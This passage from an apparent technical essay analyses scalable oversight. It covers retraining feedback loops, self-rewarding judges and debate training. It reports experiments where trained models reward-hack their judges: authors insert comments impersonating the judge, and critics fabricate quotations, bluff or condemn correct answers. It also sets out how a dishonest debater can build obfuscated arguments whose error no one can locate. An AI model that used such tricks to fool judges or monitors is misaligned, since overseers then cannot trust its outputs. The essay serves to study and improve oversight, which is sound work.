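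- The data are *ε-sensitive*: moving the parameters by a distance $d$ shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon d$. The measure of shift is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is *β-smooth*: moving a data point by some distance changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta$ times that distance, and the slope changes at most that fast with the parameters too.
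- The loss is *γ-strongly convex*: it is bowl-shaped, and its slope rises by at least $\gamma$ for each unit of distance from the bottom.

Suppose two judges differ by $d$. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slope of the average loss at any given point differs by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Since the slope rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit, the points where the two average losses are lowest are at most $\varepsilon\beta d/\gamma$ apart. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two judges by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is below 1, there is exactly one stable judge, and retraining converges to it from any initial judge. With a ratio of one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

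An example from the paper's appendix shows both outcomes. In oversight terms, let $\theta$ be the score a judge predicts for a certain style of summary. Suppose raters give that style $1 + \varepsilon\theta$, because the policy gets better at the style the more the judge rewards it. With squared loss, $\beta = \gamma$, so the ratio is $\varepsilon$, and retraining sets $\theta$ to the raters' latest score. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\theta$ starts at 0, it goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and converges to 2. If $\varepsilon = 1.5$, it goes to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and grows without limit. There is still a stable point at −2, but retraining moves $\theta$ away from it unless $\theta$ starts exactly there.

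Retraining can also cycle when the data change abruptly. Suppose a policy uses a trick whenever the judge's suspicion of it is below one half, and drops it otherwise. After the trick does harm, a judge trained only on the latest round raises its suspicion to 1. The policy drops the trick, the next batch contains no bad examples, the suspicion returns to 0, and the trick comes back. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which no stable point exists and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A judge trained on all past rounds does better here. Its suspicion goes 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and settles near one half. Old data therefore helps by preserving examples of the trick, as well as by making the training set larger. However, the policy still uses the trick in about every other round.

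### A stable judge need not be the best one

Suppose a forecaster predicts a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. The forecast is $0.5 + \theta$, and the true chance is $0.7 + 0.2\theta$. The stable forecast is 75%, with $\theta = 0.25$, because the true chance is then also 75% and retraining changes nothing. Its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83% would be wrong, since the true chance would then be 77%, but its expected squared error is only 0.183. Overstating the chance makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the misstatement adds. Retraining can't find that forecast because each round treats the data as fixed.

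Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and best models lie at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. The two are therefore close when the feedback is weak. But "best" here means only that the judge's prediction error is as low as possible. A reward model that predicts its raters' judgments perfectly may be both stable and best in this sense while the policy writes flawed code that the raters like.

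Large models break these assumptions. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly adapts the theory by letting the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. The sensitivity assumption is a more serious problem for oversight. If a judge scores two answers at 0.50 and 0.51, a tiny update can reverse their order, and a well-optimised policy then switches from one answer to the other. Wolf and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generally breaks the sensitivity condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee for iterated RLHF.

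Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". They do without these restrictions by having the developer keep several models and draw one at random for each use. For any convex loss, some such mixture is stable on average. Finding it takes a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which is infeasible even for the 70-million-parameter judge in the experiment above. The guarantee also doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

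Retraining may still converge when the theorem's condition fails. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, retraining by small gradient steps converged when $\varepsilon$ was small, although none of the values they tried satisfied the limit they had proved for that method. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that suitable regularisation can make retraining converge under strong feedback, provided that some part of the outcome, however small, does not depend on the model. In the failing example above, adding a penalty of $\theta^2$ to the loss halves each update to $(1 + 1.5\theta)/2$. The sequence then runs 0, 0.5, 0.875, 1.16 and converges to 2. The penalty also moves the stable point, which was −2 without it.

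### A frozen judge and an updated judge compared

An August 2026 experiment on images compares the two regimes directly. A weak judge must classify an image after seeing only 4 of its 36 cells. In consultancy, a proposer claims a class and picks all four cells. In debate, the proposer claims a class and then shares the choice of cells with a critic that tries to lower the judge's score for that claim. The proposer sees the whole image and claims whichever class the judge will score highest, whether or not it is correct, so the main measure is how often the claim is true.

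In the first regime the judge learned from randomly chosen cells and then stayed frozen. The experimenters varied the players' strength with a *quantilizer*, which ranks the options and picks at random from the top $k$. With $k = 1$ it always takes the best option. With $k$ at its maximum, the weakest setting, it chooses cells at random, and consultancy and debate become the same procedure, in which the proposer claims the class that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 possible selections of four cells.

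The table shows the percentage of cases in which the proposer's claim was true. "Whitened" images are altered so that a simple linear classifier can do no better than chance.

| Images | Random cells (weakest players) | Consultancy, full strength | Four-turn debate, full strength | Classifier that sees the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 99.7 |
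| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 90.5 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 69.6 |

Consultancy lost between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points as the consultant grew stronger, while debate stayed within about four points of where it began. But even at the strength where it did best, debate beat random cells by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. The critic seems mainly to have kept the proposer from making the rare selections that fool the judge, without helping the judge work out anything new.

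In the second regime the judge kept learning. At every step its current scores determined the players' moves, and it then took one training step towards the image's true label. It also saw the proposer's claimed class. Debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. On MNIST the proposer's claim was true 94.4% of the time under consultancy, 93.4 to 94.1% under two-turn debate and 88.3 to 88.9% under four-turn debate, depending on the scoring rule. On whitened FashionMNIST the figures were 75.5%, 75.4 to 76.2% and 65.5 to 67.5%. Nobody has clearly explained why four turns did worse than two. Hiding which player had revealed which cell made little difference, so the judges were hardly using the adversarial structure.

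In this experiment, adding a critic and updating the judge protected against the same weakness. The results for the frozen and learning judges aren't perfectly comparable, though, because the learning judge also faced weaker optimisation. Its players sampled only 1,296 plays per image, while the frozen judge's players searched every possible play.

The learning judge mostly came to accept the proposer's claim. It still gave lower scores to false claims that the visible cells exposed, so the proposer usually scored best by making the true claim. But four cells can't expose every false claim, and the proposer kept making the false claims that scored higher than the true one. Once the judge has learned all it can from these plays, training stops improving it, and the loop can settle well below full accuracy. On whitened FashionMNIST, accuracy reached about 75%, although a helpful choice of four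 cells would have let even the frozen judge reach 97%.

The experimenters abandoned a variant that performed much worse. They trained the judge to predict only whether the proposer's claim was correct, instead of predicting the class. With ten of the 13 judges trained this way, the accuracy of the proposer's claims fell to chance level, about 10%, while the judge's training loss fell steadily. This is probably because a judge that predicts almost every claim is false makes few errors once almost every claim is false. Such a judge is useless for oversight, even though it predicts well on the data it helps to create.

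These results are optimistic for two reasons. First, the judge learned from true labels, which overseers don't have for work they can't check. Second, only the judge learned, while the players had no parameters and computed good replies to the current judge. This ruled out the cycling that can occur when two learners keep adapting to each other.

### When the model is its own judge

Some developers avoid collecting fresh labels by letting the current model judge its own outputs. In *self-rewarding* training, the model writes several answers, scores them and learns from the scores. The updated model then does the scoring in the next round. The judge keeps up with the policy because they are the same model, but nothing outside the model corrects it. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) use *evaluator drift* to mean changes in the criteria a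 system uses to judge its own updates. They warn that if an evaluator learns from outputs it selected earlier, its blind spots may grow stronger with each round.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of this training in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. If each round multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of half its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1, the ratio between any two answers' probabilities is raised to the power 1.5 every round. A wrong answer that starts at 60%, against 40% for the right one, reaches about 96% after five rounds, and the right answer would reach the same figure if the starting probabilities were swapped. The two basins of attraction meet at 50%, so the truth affects the outcome only through the model's starting probabilities. Training of this kind can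 make a model more consistent on questions where it already favours the right answer, and more confidently wrong on the rest.

Models that give an explicit verdict on a finished answer can fail too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* trained Qwen3 models on grade-school maths against their own verdicts, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%, according to an answer key the judge never saw.

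Keeping some human data is one safeguard. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* concludes from experiments with a system called URPO that purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable internal judge, and that training still needs external human preferences.

A change in procedure made a larger difference in the maths experiment. When the judge was told to recompute the solution while assessing the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the candidate answer. When the training reward came from verdicts that did not rely on the candidate's answer, the rate stayed at zero throughout self-play. But the method needs a judge that can solve the problem itself, which the judge cannot do when the system is more capable than it is.

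## Debate as a game that two models learn

A judge that cannot solve a problem may still be able to follow an argument about it. Debate therefore gives the policy an opponent that is rewarded for finding faults, while the judge can stay frozen. But the policy and its opponent are both learning, so the best strategy for each depends on what the other is currently doing. For debate to work, honest play must be an equilibrium, and training must reach that equilibrium and stay there. The image experiment avoided this difficulty because its players computed each move from scratch instead of learning.

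### Two learners going in circles

Suppose an author can cut corners either in a program's logic or in its tests, and a critic has time to inspect only one of them. Let $x$ be the author's leaning, positive for the logic and negative for the tests, and let $y$ be the critic's leaning on the same scale. The critic gains $xy$ and the author loses $xy$. The critic therefore benefits from leaning the same way as the author, who benefits from leaning away from the critic. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$.

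Suppose both players repeatedly take a small step, of size $\eta$, in whichever direction improves their own payoff:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding these gives $x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$, so every step takes the pair further from the equilibrium. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows by a factor of $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ in 100 steps, during which the players go round the equilibrium about one and a half times. The updates are not random, and each player correctly improves its reply to the other's last position, but by then the other player has moved. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, use this game to explain why it is hard to train pairs of networks in which one produces fake images and the other tries to detect them.

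Smaller learning steps make the distance grow more slowly, but they never make it shrink. A thousand steps of size 0.01 cover about as many laps as 100 steps of size 0.1, and they increase the distance by only 5%.

Taking turns helps more, because when the critic reacts to the author's new position instead of the old one, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ stays constant. With $\eta = 0.1$, the players circle forever, and their distance from the equilibrium stays within about 5% of its starting value. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) finds an advantage for alternating updates across several popular training methods.

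The average position of the circling players approaches the equilibrium. After 1,000 alternating steps of size 0.1, it is at most about 2% as far from the equilibrium as the players' starting point. With simultaneous steps, by contrast, Gidel and colleagues show that even the average diverges. Using the average would mean picking a past version of the player at random for each game, but a developer usually deploys the latest version, which is as far from the equilibrium as ever. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes more generally that guarantees about averages do not show whether a system settles or cycles.

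*Extrapolation* can make the latest version converge. Each player computes where an ordinary step would take both players, then moves from its current position according to the payoffs at that predicted point. This multiplies the squared distance by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$ at each step, so 100 steps of size 0.1 reduce the distance to 61% of its starting value.

Another option is to let one player lead. Suppose the critic's leaning must lie between −1 and 1, and the critic adapts fully before each of the author's steps. The critic goes to whichever extreme matches the author's leaning, and the author loses $|x|$. This gives the author an ordinary minimisation problem. Ten steps of size 0.1 take it from $x = 1$ to about zero, and it then stays within one step of zero. The critic may never settle, since its best reply flips whenever $x$ changes sign, but that may not matter because Kenton and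 colleagues plan to deploy only the author's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. In practice, letting the author lead means training the critic faster. This may not work with real models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) updated one player five times as often as the other in a related scheme, prover–estimator debate, and still got degenerate strategies.

### Learning when any sentence is a move

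In the toy game each player adjusts one number, but a debater can say anything. If a response is 1,000 bits long, there are $N = 2^{1000}$ possible responses, and no algorithm can keep a score for each. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask what players can still learn in such a game.

Chen and colleagues measure learning by *regret*, which is the reward the best single response would have earned over all $T$ rounds, minus the reward the player actually earned. If both players' average regret per round goes to zero in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium. They assume that each player has an *oracle*, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. In practice, a language model serves as the oracle.

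Even with an exact oracle, an efficient algorithm's regret can grow with $\sqrt{N}$ unless the game has further structure, and this is too large to be useful when $N$ is $2^{1000}$. If the oracle adds random noise to each response's total before choosing the best, regret grows only with $\sqrt{T \ln N}$. Noise helps because a player who always chooses the exact best response switches completely whenever a different response takes the lead, and an opponent can exploit that. For 1,000-bit responses, $\ln N$ is about 693, so average regret falls to 0.1 after roughly 69,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

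This result is encouraging about the number of moves, but it again concerns average play. It also assumes an oracle that finds the best reply among all possible sentences. The judge's verdicts determine the payoffs, so equilibrium play need not be honest.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 reading questions. The judge chose the right answer more often when the debaters saw slightly randomised scores and sampled their words more randomly (p = 0.045). That was the best of three noisy variants, and its result wouldn't be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three. The experiment didn't change any model's weights, so it doesn't test whether training converges.

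### Training models to win debates

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave an early sign that debate training could help. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model defended assigned answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

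In a tournament between debaters from different stages of training, the estimated win rate rose from 31% for the initial model to 67% for the final one. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. Their win rates under the original judge and another judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who had probably learned more tricks that worked only on the judge they trained against.

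Refutation contributed little in this study, though debate is supposed to work by it. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time with two opposing arguments written independently. Because the experimenters assigned the answers, the study could only show whether the judge improved, not whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

### Debate against a frozen judge

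In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested that with full reinforcement learning. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both author and critic, under different instructions. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeded it.

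Both players had reasoning that neither the judge nor the opponent could see. For each problem, the training procedure picked one turn of the debate at random, generated the earlier turns once, and then sampled several versions of the chosen turn. It played each version through to a verdict and rewarded it based on that verdict. Training used no correct answers, except in a comparison run that rewarded the author for being right.

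| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and true rewards. The estimated probability that debate has the higher peak is 99.87%. This estimate is overconfident, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

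The more important difference appeared after the peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell while reward kept rising. With one, accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge using the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC),

$$\text{MCC} = (h - f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}},$$

where $h$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, $p$ is the share of all answers that are right, and $q$ is the share of all answers that it accepts. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. Plain agreement can look better than that. If an author is right three quarters of the time and a judge accepts three quarters of answers at random, they agree with the truth 62.5% of the time, but the MCC is 0. The MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

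The author without a critic learned some blatant tricks. By 30% of the way through training, it was inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions, and by 60% it did so in almost all of them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. These tricks seem to spread easily from problem to problem. The gap between reward on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when the reward came from the judge than when it came from true answers, probably because an author can exploit one flaw in a judge on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. Under debate, the author still took shortcuts late in training but didn't show the same hacking behaviour.

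Slower learning could also explain the higher peak. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the author. The author in a debate therefore learned more slowly, which alone would delay reward hacking. A single-player run at the reduced rate would help to separate the effects of debate and slower learning, as would plotting accuracy against how far each policy had moved from its start.

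### Checking for cycles with cross-play

The win rate between the current author and the current critic can hold steady before training has settled, either because both improve equally fast or because they cycle through the same strategies. *Cross-play* distinguishes these cases by matching versions from different points in training. Kenton and colleagues played each author against critics from up to 5% of the training run earlier or later, and did the same for each critic.

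Later versions of the author model beat the same critic more often until about 40% of the way through training. Later versions of the critic did better against the same author until about 25%. After those points, neither model improved consistently, and Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling.

In the toy game, players circling the equilibrium always improve against their opponent's current position, so cross-play between neighbouring versions would show both of them improving forever. The flat results after 40% are therefore evidence against a fast cycle as well as against further progress. A slow cycle might still change too little over 5% of the run to measure. Matching versions far apart would be a stronger test, because an advantage that came from cycling would reverse as the gap grew, unlike one that came from real progress. In the toy game, an author has its largest average advantage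 when it is a quarter of a lap ahead of its critic, no advantage at half a lap, and an equally large disadvantage at three quarters.

### The advantage of speaking last

The stable runs all had a strict limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The author's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge unless something restrains the players.

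The critic has an advantage because it writes its critique after seeing the answer. If $J(a,c)$ is the judge's score for answer $a$ after critique $c$, an author facing the strongest critic gets

$$\min_c J(a,c),$$

and training looks for the answer that makes this as large as possible. That is what debate should do, since the best answer is then the one that survives the harshest criticism. But if some critique can make the judge reject any answer at all, this minimum is zero for every $a$. Right and wrong answers then earn the same reward, and the author has nothing to learn from.

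Ideally, a word limit gives the critic enough room to expose a real error but too little to obscure a sound answer. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game. A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and on harder tasks any limit long enough to expose an error could also be long enough to obscure a sound answer.

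Even with the limit, critics quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, as well as pointing out steps that the author had skipped. Critics told to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, just like critics told to attack. Kenton and colleagues accept this to some extent, since a critic that lies can still push the author towards better answers. But if critics win mainly by bluffing, they may not push the author towards the truth.

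### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. Reward hacking began sooner, but adding a critic slowed it, and letting the author answer the critic slowed it further. With this rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge was nearly as high as under the normal judge without a rebuttal. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, probably because one critique was already enough to keep its verdicts reliable.

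The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's, but with the rebuttal it fell no faster than the normal judge's did under ordinary debate. How quickly a judge gets worse may therefore matter more than how good it is at the start. The arguments did not improve. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem, and the author replied in capital letters.

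*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports a different pattern on code and logic tasks, where most of the benefit came from the critic's first message and removing the rebuttals barely changed the judge's performance. That study involved no training. A rebuttal may add little information to a single debate and still be useful in training, where it reduces the critic's reward for bluffing.

Kenton and colleagues also told the author to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, and one solution contained the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training raised peak accuracy to about the normal level, with or without a critic. In the runs with the weakened judge, they told the critic to mislead as well. The critic fabricated errors throughout training and the judge kept believing it, but the author still reached roughly the usual accuracy for debate. Apparently, the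 author could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. As Kenton and colleagues say, this is a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a tendency learned in training.

One possible reason debate stopped short of the 77.3% achieved with true rewards is that the judge is hard to persuade of the truth. A critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues trained it on the correct verdicts, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict.

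### Harsh critics and better answers

A separate experiment in 2026 tested a critic without such a tight limit. It used the harder problems in MATH, a public collection of competition questions. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of Qwen3-30B. The experimenters compared consultancy, two forms of debate and training on true answers, with one run of each.

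Under the weak judge, the author's accuracy rose most with true answers, less in the debates and least in consultancy. But in the longer debate, where the critic spoke twice and had the last word, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The critic also learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the author could no longer reply. The decline was slower and milder under the stronger judge.

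Answers can improve while verdicts get worse, because the author model only needs right answers to earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but after harsh critiques accepts only 20% and 5%. If 80% of answers are right, the judge's agreement with the truth falls from 86% to 35%. Right answers still earn more reward, though the difference has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.15. The danger is that the difference shrinks to zero, which probably happened when Kenton and colleagues ran debates without a word limit.

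The rise in accuracy may also have been unusually easy to achieve. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of these problems, and suggest that the experiment's limit of 768 tokens (roughly 600 words) per turn artificially weakened it. If so, some of the improvement could have come from learning to work within the limit.

The experimenters think the critiques are harsh because the critic in their game always benefits from a rejection and speaks last. They suggest penalising critiques that the author can show are spurious, or having both players write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the game robust or just expose subtler failures.

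They also distinguish the starting point of training, which is set by the prompts and initial weights, from its dynamics. The order of turns, what each player sees, and the rule for winning determine how training moves and which equilibria exist. In the toy game, the players' initial leanings set the size of the circle, while the update rule determines whether it grows. If a game has several equilibria, the dynamics determine the basin of attraction of each, and training moves toward the equilibrium whose basin contains the starting point.

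This suggests that a better prompt does little to fix a badly designed game. For example, the honest-broker critics' instructions affected their behavior at the start of training but not at the end. Short experiments can therefore mislead, because the effects of a prompt may disappear with more training.

### An untrained critic that did as well

The research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to study these games. Instead of training the models, its researchers sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in longer debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A judge scored every resulting debate. This took more than 52,000 model calls and about $500 per question.

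With all the scores in hand, the researchers could simulate stronger or weaker players by best-of-$n$ selection. In a pool of $N$ answers, the one with the $k$-th lowest score wins a best-of-$n$ draw with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 answers and $n = 10$, the top answer wins 18% of the time. For the critic, the ranking is reversed because a lower score from the judge is better. The researchers first selected critiques for each solution, then selected solutions by how well they withstood those critiques. This let the researchers vary the strength of the two players independently.

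In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides and Qwen3.6-35B judged answers to 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On programming and proofs, selecting answers by the judge's score alone eventually favoured wrong answers. Adding a critic reduced this problem and raised accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference compared with using an ordinary prompted critic.

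That average concealed differences between questions. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming questions, and Arcadia Alignment attributes this to their ability to find a numerical counterexample. In one of its examples, a program used a formula to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For the smallest star with two arms, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and identified no fault, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. A strong critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, so the judge was right to reject the program, but the critique that persuaded it was also wrong. Selecting critiques by their effect on the judge therefore doesn't ensure that they are true, even when the judge reaches the right verdict.

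The researchers don't conclude that optimising critics is useless. Their estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, so they would miss a small effect. The questions may also have been too easy, or the selection of answers too weak, to require a better critic. A follow-up analysis found that sampling many critiques helped a lot, mainly through averaging. Choosing the harshest critique added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals.

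### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues conclude the opposite: they call it essential to train the critic alongside the author. In their preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, but they give no figures for those runs and don't name the critics. The three experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Kenton and colleagues | MATH experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
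|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation of the author | Long reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, about 100 steps | Best of up to 20 answers |
| Main judge | Flash Lite, reasoning step by step, eight votes | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.6-35B, one-word verdict |
| Tasks | Hard maths with room to improve | Maths that the model could mostly solve | 28 programming, puzzle and proof questions |
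| Critic | Private reasoning, at most 150 visible words | Up to 768 tokens per turn | No private reasoning, up to three paragraphs |
| Effect of optimising the critic | Essential | Not tested separately | None measurable |

The strength of optimisation is probably the most important difference. A frozen critic and a frozen judge act as one larger frozen judge, because the expected verdict on a given answer never changes. It may make fewer mistakes than the judge alone, but an author trained against it for long enough should find the rest. A critic that keeps learning can respond as the author finds them. Best-of-20 selection moves the author only about two nats from its starting point, which may be too little to show the difference between a frozen critic and a learning one. If so, a frozen critic would delay reward hacking without preventing it, and both teams could be right about their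 own setting.

That doesn't explain why Kenton and colleagues found no benefit at all from frozen critics. The critics' instructions may be part of the reason. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede. Kenton and colleagues' critics often conceded early in training, and a frozen critic with similar instructions would keep doing so. Training may therefore have helped their critics partly by teaching them not to concede, which Arcadia Alignment achieved with a prompt.

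Averaging could matter too. Arcadia Alignment averaged over 50 critiques of each solution for its unoptimised critic, whereas Kenton and colleagues judged each solution after a single critique. Averaging makes the reward much steadier, so an untrained critic looks better than it would in ordinary training.

The judges also differ, but this is less likely to be the cause. Arcadia Alignment repeated the programming test with a judge that reasoned before answering, and optimising the critic still made no clear difference.

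*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for training the critic. It trained critics to name one likely fault in a text or program, such as a false statement or an input on which the code fails. An outside tool then checked whether the fault was real. Critics that kept learning worked better than fixed ones. For eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model, the method reached a factual accuracy of 88.9%, against 86.7% for a method that checked every fact and needed 5.7 times as many checks. But these critics were not rewarded for inventing faults. The result shows that training a critic helps when its claims are reliably checked, which a fallible judge cannot guarantee.

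An experiment could settle the disagreement by training the same author against the same frozen judge under four conditions: no critic, a frozen critic, a critic that learns alongside the author, and a frozen copy of that critic from the end of its training. All the critics should have the same word limit and the same instruction never to concede. The author should have the same learning rate and number of samples in every condition. Training should continue well past the point where accuracy without a critic starts to fall.

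If accuracy holds up equally against the frozen and the learning critic, training the critic is unnecessary. If it eventually falls only against the frozen critic, Arcadia Alignment's null result came from stopping too early. Testing against a frozen copy of the trained critic would show whether the author needs an opponent that keeps adapting or just a skilled one. The test would have to be large, since the gain that Kenton and colleagues found was only about two percentage points. At 75% accuracy, each version would need about 3,750 held-out problems for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error. Each version would also need several runs.

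## Arguments that turn on small errors

Even a well-trained critic can defeat a wrong answer only by finding a fault in it, and this gets harder as the argument for the answer gets longer. In the code example from the first section, 14 exchanges narrowed a dispute over 10,000 lines to a single line. That works only if the critic knows at each step which half contains the fault. A critic that has to guess reaches the faulty line about once in 16,000 debates.

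*Recursive debate* is the general name for this kind of game. One debater splits its claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to check. The purpose is to save work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers an AI system that reasons in large steps, each of which must be expanded into many small ones before a person can follow it. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 large steps, each standing for 1,000 small ones. Writing everything out takes a million steps. In a two-level debate, the system writes its 1,000 large steps, the opponent challenges one, and the system expands only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if the opponent can't tell which step to challenge, someone has to expand them all, which takes the full million.

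### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules to stop debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of their words. They then found the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew had a fatal error, but neither side could locate the error.

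A simple example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and there is no publicly known way to find them efficiently. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors other than 1 and itself, and splits this into two subclaims, that there is no such factor below some value $X$ and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that the argument is wrong but not which half to attack. A debater who could always pick the right half would find the smaller factor in about 1,000 rounds.

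The honest debater can point to the primality test instead, but then has to prove that the test works. The dishonest debater can reply that some step of this proof must be wrong, without saying which. The judge now faces two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error. Every step in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect factoring itself to cause trouble, because the honest debater could probably explain why errors in a proof about primality are easier to find than factors. They were more worried by the physics problems, for which they could build misleading arguments that looked like honest ones. When they wrote out parts of two honest arguments, one already had more than 20 steps with only one branch followed to the end. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side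 with the honest debater on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

A debater can build such an argument for a false claim $F$ by picking a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and asserting both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these assertions is false (the first if $A$ is false, the second if $A$ is true), and someone who doesn't know whether $A$ is true can't tell which. Later splits need a different form, because the assertion being split may be true. To defend $A$, the debater picks a new statement $B$ and asserts $B \Rightarrow A$ ("if $B$, then $A$") and $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$. If $A$ is true, both assertions are true. If $A$ is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on $B$. The debater can split every later assertion the same way, using a new statement each time. After ten levels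 there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one is false. The debater doesn't need to know where the error is, so this takes little skill or computation.

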